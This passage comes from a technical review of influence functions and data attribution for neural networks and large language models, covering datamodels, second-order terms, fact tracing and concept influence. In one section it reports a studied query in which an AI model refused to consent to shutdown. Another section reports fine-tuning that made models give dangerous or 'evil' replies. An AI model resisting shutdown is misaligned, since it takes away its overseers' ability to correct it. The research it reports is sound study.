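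The CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. On new subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected margins. Even with half of the data missing, the average outcome of training a deep network was close to a sum of the separate effects of individual training examples.

This result limits how important interactions can be, but it doesn't show that a first-order influence function is accurate. A linear function fitted to random halves of the training set differs from the tangent at the full dataset. Suppose the model gets an image right (output 1) if at least one of two near-duplicates is in the training set, and otherwise gets it wrong (output 0). Removing either duplicate from the full data changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. Over random halves, including one duplicate raises the average output by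 0.5, so the fitted function gives each a score of 0.5. It predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 when zero, one and two duplicates are present, whereas the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

In this example, the separate effects explain two thirds of the variance and the interaction explains the other third. Harmonic analysis generalizes this calculation by splitting the variance of any function of the training subset into parts for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies it to data attribution. A linear datamodel can capture only the part for single examples. If the correlation for one test image is 0.99, at most about 2% of the variance can come from interactions. If the 0.99 was computed across many images, the share could be larger, because some images are easier than others whatever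 the subset, and this raises the correlation.

Ilyas and Engstrom cite the same work for the result that, when training is not smooth, no accurate method can have a natural additivity property that nearly all known attribution methods share. The datamodel results are compatible with this because they describe an average over training runs, which can respond smoothly even when each run does not.

Some methods add interactions directly. In one step of gradient descent, examples with gradients $g_i$ move the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i g_i$. To second order, the test loss $f$ changes by

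$$-\eta\sum_i\nabla f^\top g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}g_i^\top\,\nabla^2\!f\,g_j.$$

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, whose second-order version splits each interaction equally between its two examples, so that every example gets its own score. This interaction term lowers the credit of examples that duplicate others in the same batch. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it matters less when steps are small. Because the method adds up its scores step by step, it leaves out interactions between examples in different batches and the effect of each step on later ones, both of which build up in a long run.

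### Large and coherent removals

For small removals of training data in smoothly trained networks, a better first-order estimate raises the LDS from 0.25 to 0.96, so truncation is not the main reason standard influence functions do poorly there. Bae and colleagues likewise found that linearization was the smallest or nearly the smallest part of the gap for single deletions.

Truncation matters more when the removed examples have something in common. Lee and colleagues trained models on arithmetic in four formats, one of which was the format used in the test. Blocks in this format were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of scores, so their average score was close to zero. Adding up their scores would therefore suggest that the format hardly mattered. Yet when they deleted all the blocks in this format, an eighth of the total, and retrained, the model solved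 none of the 200 test problems. After a random deletion of the same size, it solved 148 on average.

The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because the scores described changes in loss over 100 steps, while the deletion test measured accuracy after eight passes over the remaining blocks. But we would expect this result if many examples teach the same skill, like the four copies of $(1,1)$ in the five-point regression.

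A second-order correction has the best chance of helping when the training recipe is smooth, the first derivative is exact and the removal is large. MAGIC at 20% removal meets all three conditions. Differentiating its scores once more in the direction of the chosen removal would give the second-order term without building a matrix of all the interactions, though each removal would need its own calculation, as with the second-order group formula. Ilyas and Engstrom stop at first order, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy this correction would recover.

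### What one seed predicts about the next

A ranking that scores near-perfectly with a fixed seed may not hold in a new run. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. The same formats stood out each time, but the individual blocks at the top changed almost completely.

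Someone asking why an existing model made a mistake needs the effect on that particular model, which an exact derivative can predict if they can reproduce the original training run. Cleaning data for the next model instead requires the average effect over random seeds.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest getting that average by running MAGIC with several seeds, but it could take many. Suppose the effects of individual examples have a correlation of 0.05 between seeds, about what K and Søgaard found for leave-one-out retraining on digits, and the differences between seeds are independent noise. Scores that were exact for each seed would then have a correlation of 0.72 with the average effects when averaged over 20 seeds, and 0.92 when averaged over 100. Each seed takes as much computation as three to five training runs, so 100 seeds would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs for each test example.

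## What influence scores recover in language models

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for each training example, and even a small model in one of the experiments below was trained on 146 million sentences. To judge influence scores, researchers instead read the top-ranked texts, check whether those texts state the fact the model recalled, or retrain a smaller or fine-tuned model without a whole group of examples. These tests can show that the scores are useful, but most of them can't measure how far a first-order estimate is from the true effect of removal.

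### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for four pretrained models from Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to vision transformers with 300 million parameters.

They studied queries made up of a prompt and a completion, and measured the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Some queries were simple, such as naming the first president of the United States. Others came from conversations with an AI assistant, including one in which the assistant refused to consent to a shutdown. For each query, they looked for the 512-token sequences of pretraining text that most raised the log-probability of the completion.

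"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used EK-FAC, which replaces the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert, to make inverse-Hessian-vector products practical to compute. But every candidate sequence still needed a gradient, and computing gradients for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 sequences with the most distinctive words in common with the query, which misses any influence between texts that share an idea but few words. For most of its analysis, the paper instead scored at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and compressed the query gradients so that one pass could serve many queries. Those sequences were still a fraction of the corpus, so the search probably missed some with more influence than the ones it found. The paper also held the attention layers fixed and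 computed influence only through the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining, which they thought would take too much compute and poorly match what influence functions estimate. They did this for several small networks and for the 810-million-parameter model, where they approximated the PBRF for five queries by running many optimization steps. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and both agreed with it better than plain gradient dot products did.

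This comparison is evidence about first-order error, because the PBRF keeps the nonlinearity that the estimate drops. It doesn't cover the three larger language models or the gaps between the PBRF and retraining, which were much larger than the linearization error in the image networks that Bae and colleagues tested.

Grosse and colleagues compared smaller and larger models by reading the top-ranked training sequences. For the shutdown query, the top 20 sequences for the smallest model shared little with the query except short strings of words. The top sequence for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon a ship's computer named Hal, and another followed a man close to death in a desert. From these readings, they conclude that larger models generalize at a more abstract level. They also found that a training sequence had almost no influence unless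 phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

The contrast between model sizes appeared across many queries, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it is easy to find a theme that connects two texts after seeing that they ranked together, and no one has confirmed by retraining a model that the desert story affected the reply. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually displayed the next-ranked sequence instead. They don't know whether the spurious-looking sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. The largest models also needed a further approximation of the curvature within each layer, so the models differed in more than size.

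An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the completion by about 2.7. Across eight queries, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Each completion therefore seems to depend on many sequences, so higher-order terms are more likely to matter for groups of sequences than for any single sequence.

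### Finding the documents that state a fact

Checking for facts is a more objective test than reading for themes. If a model correctly names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, we can check whether the top-ranked texts contain that fact.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced a method called TrackStar and compared it with several others, including BM25. TrackStar is similar to TRAK but scales every gradient to the same length and fits its curvature correction to the task. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding texts that state the fact being traced.

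*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked documents in only 30% to 55% of cases.

A document that states a fact need not be the one that most influenced the model, so these results don't necessarily show that influence functions fail. If a thousand documents name the capital of Poland, deleting any one changes almost nothing, and a perfect leave-one-out estimate would give each a score near zero. Texts that don't state the fact can also make the right answer more likely. For example, frequent mentions of Warsaw could make the model more likely to answer "Warsaw" to any question about a Polish city.

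BM25 also ranks documents without using the model, so it would return the same ranking for a model that had never been trained on them. Being a better search engine therefore doesn't make it a better estimate of the effect of removing a document from the training data.

Other experiments suggest that both direct statements of a fact and indirect evidence for it matter. Sindlinger and colleagues cite studies in which models were less likely to learn a fact when mentions of the people and places in it were removed or disguised. They also cite one in which models recalled facts whose two entities never appeared together in any matching training text. The researchers attributed this to the models guessing common answers and transferring knowledge from related facts.

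Redundancy can't explain every failure, though. In 2022, Akyürek and coauthors fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know (Sindlinger and colleagues also describe this experiment). The fine-tuning examples were the obvious source of the new knowledge, yet BM25, a keyword search method, was still better than TracIn at finding them. Whatever the explanation, keyword search is a sensible place to start for someone who wants to find the text behind a factual claim.

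### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find the sentences a model had learned from. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, then trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences containing that pattern or those facts. If only the first model got a test item right, they treated the removed sentences as the source of that ability.

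The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million or 356 million parameters. Training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and a separate model for facts used 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The grammar tests asked whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one:

- *Quantifiers after "there"*: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
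- *Polarity items*, words that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- *Question order*: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".
- *Reflexives*: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

They scored about five million sentences for each test. To isolate the grammatical pattern, they ranked the sentences by influence on the correct sentence minus influence on the incorrect one. They compared TrackStar with K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, and with gradient similarity, which ignores curvature.

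The table gives the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, averaged over the items that only the model with full data got right.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
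| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every pattern, so a better approximation of the curvature can help considerably. But a curvature correction can also hurt, as it did for TrackStar on question order. The extra correction in EK-FAC made little difference compared with K-FAC.

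BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time. That test is easy for a keyword method because the two sentences differ only in the reflexive word. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on question order and did worse on the other two patterns.

Facts were harder. For the model trained on openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities of the fact, compared with at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

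BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, apparently contradicting the earlier studies, but much of the difference comes from how the sentences were ranked. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a keyword method little to match except the word "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their scores for the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

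### What the other top sentences contained

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target pattern were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For polarity items, some of these sentences contained a negation but no polarity item.

For facts, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the list. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text. A few sentences stated the same relation with a different answer, such as one about the capital of Germany.

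Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the top examples are relevant on average but often lack the target property. This seems right, although some apparent misses may be errors in the tests. Their filter for question order found only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

The choice of test items is a bigger problem for facts. The model trained on openly licensed text got 52 facts right only with the full data, and another 30 only with the filtered data. On Wikipedia, the counts were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering sometimes removed a competing answer. For example, removing "Warsaw" could lead the model to correctly name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

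Chance could also explain many of these reversals, since each comparison used a single pair of models that saw their data in different orders. If so, many of the 52 facts may also have changed by chance rather than because of the removed sentences. The grammar results fit this explanation, since 103 items reversed for reflexives, where the scores recovered the fewest target sentences, compared with one each for quantifiers and polarity items. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their main conclusions held when they required clearer differences between the two models, but repeating the training with several seeds would be a better test.

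Even without these problems, the experiment would not measure first-order error, because a method could find every target sentence and still badly mispredict the effect of removing them. Retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not which of them mattered most. Scaling divides each example's gradient by a different number, so the scores no longer estimate removal effects, even up to a common factor.

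### Measuring a concept instead of a sentence

The scores so far concern the probability of particular words, but someone who asks why a model gives cruel advice wants to explain the cruelty rather than the exact wording of one reply. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a single reply as the query favors training texts with similar wording. It cites a 2024 paper by Li and coauthors, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, as evidence that large scores can accompany negligible changes in the meaning of a model's behavior. This could happen if the probability of a particular wording changes while the model keeps giving the same kind of answer.

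Their method leaves the influence formula alone and changes the output. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's internal activations that tracks a concept, for example by training a simple classifier on those activations. Write $a(x,\theta)$ for the activations on a test input $x$ at one layer. The new output is $f_v=v^\top a(x,\theta)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present, and the influence of a training example $z$ is

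$$-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is still a first-order estimate. Kowal and colleagues also derive faster scores by replacing the curvature and other matrices with the identity. They call these scores "first-order approximations" of this one, using "first-order" in a different sense. The simplest, Vector Filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and about 1,170 seconds with the full method, not counting the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

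Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the training examples by score, removed those at the top or bottom, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the results for traits such as "evil".

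The concept scores beat ordinary influence functions on all the datasets. Training on only the top-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the whole mixture. The simpler scores did well when the bad examples resembled the test conversations, but did much worse on data such as faulty solutions to school math problems.

They then tried a real dataset of conversations with human-written replies. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Vector Filter did best here. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same ability score with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

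Removing the chosen examples in these experiments changed the retrained model, so the rankings contain information about cause and effect. But the experiments don't measure how accurate the scores are, because Kowal and colleagues compared how much the ratings moved without predicting the size of the change for any group. Ordinary influence functions may also have done worse mainly because they measured the wrong output. On three of the four synthetic datasets, the concept scores and the ordinary ones correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used the same model and the same approximation of the curvature. Li, Zhao and colleagues call this kind of disagreement a specification mismatch, and higher-order terms for the original output would not remove it.

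Vector Filter's success on real data supports the same conclusion. It uses no gradients or curvature, so it can't estimate removal effects well in general, but it was the best method for choosing safe training data. For that task, picking the right concept mattered more than computing an accurate derivative.

### Whether higher-order terms would help

These studies all use first-order influence scores, and none compares them with a second-order estimate. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest trying the interaction-aware scores of Heo and colleagues next. In their own experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Heo and colleagues measured task performance, not removal effects.

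The best evidence on first-order error in a large language model is MAGIC's near-perfect linear datamodeling score (LDS) on Gemma-2B, which left little for higher-order terms to improve. But that test removed small random subsets of the training data, and the sentences that teach a model to use reflexives are neither random nor independent of one another.

Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar models would suit a test of that harder case. For each pattern, they already have one model trained with the relevant sentences and one trained without them. A first-order estimate would add up the influence of the removed sentences on each test item. A Newton step would use the same gradients but fit K-FAC only to the sentences that remain. The test would compare both predictions with the measured changes in log-probability. It would need gradients at their original lengths and several training runs per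 pattern, preferably with the remaining sentences in the same order. If the removed sentences supply much of the curvature in the directions that matter for the pattern, the Newton step should predict the changes more accurately.
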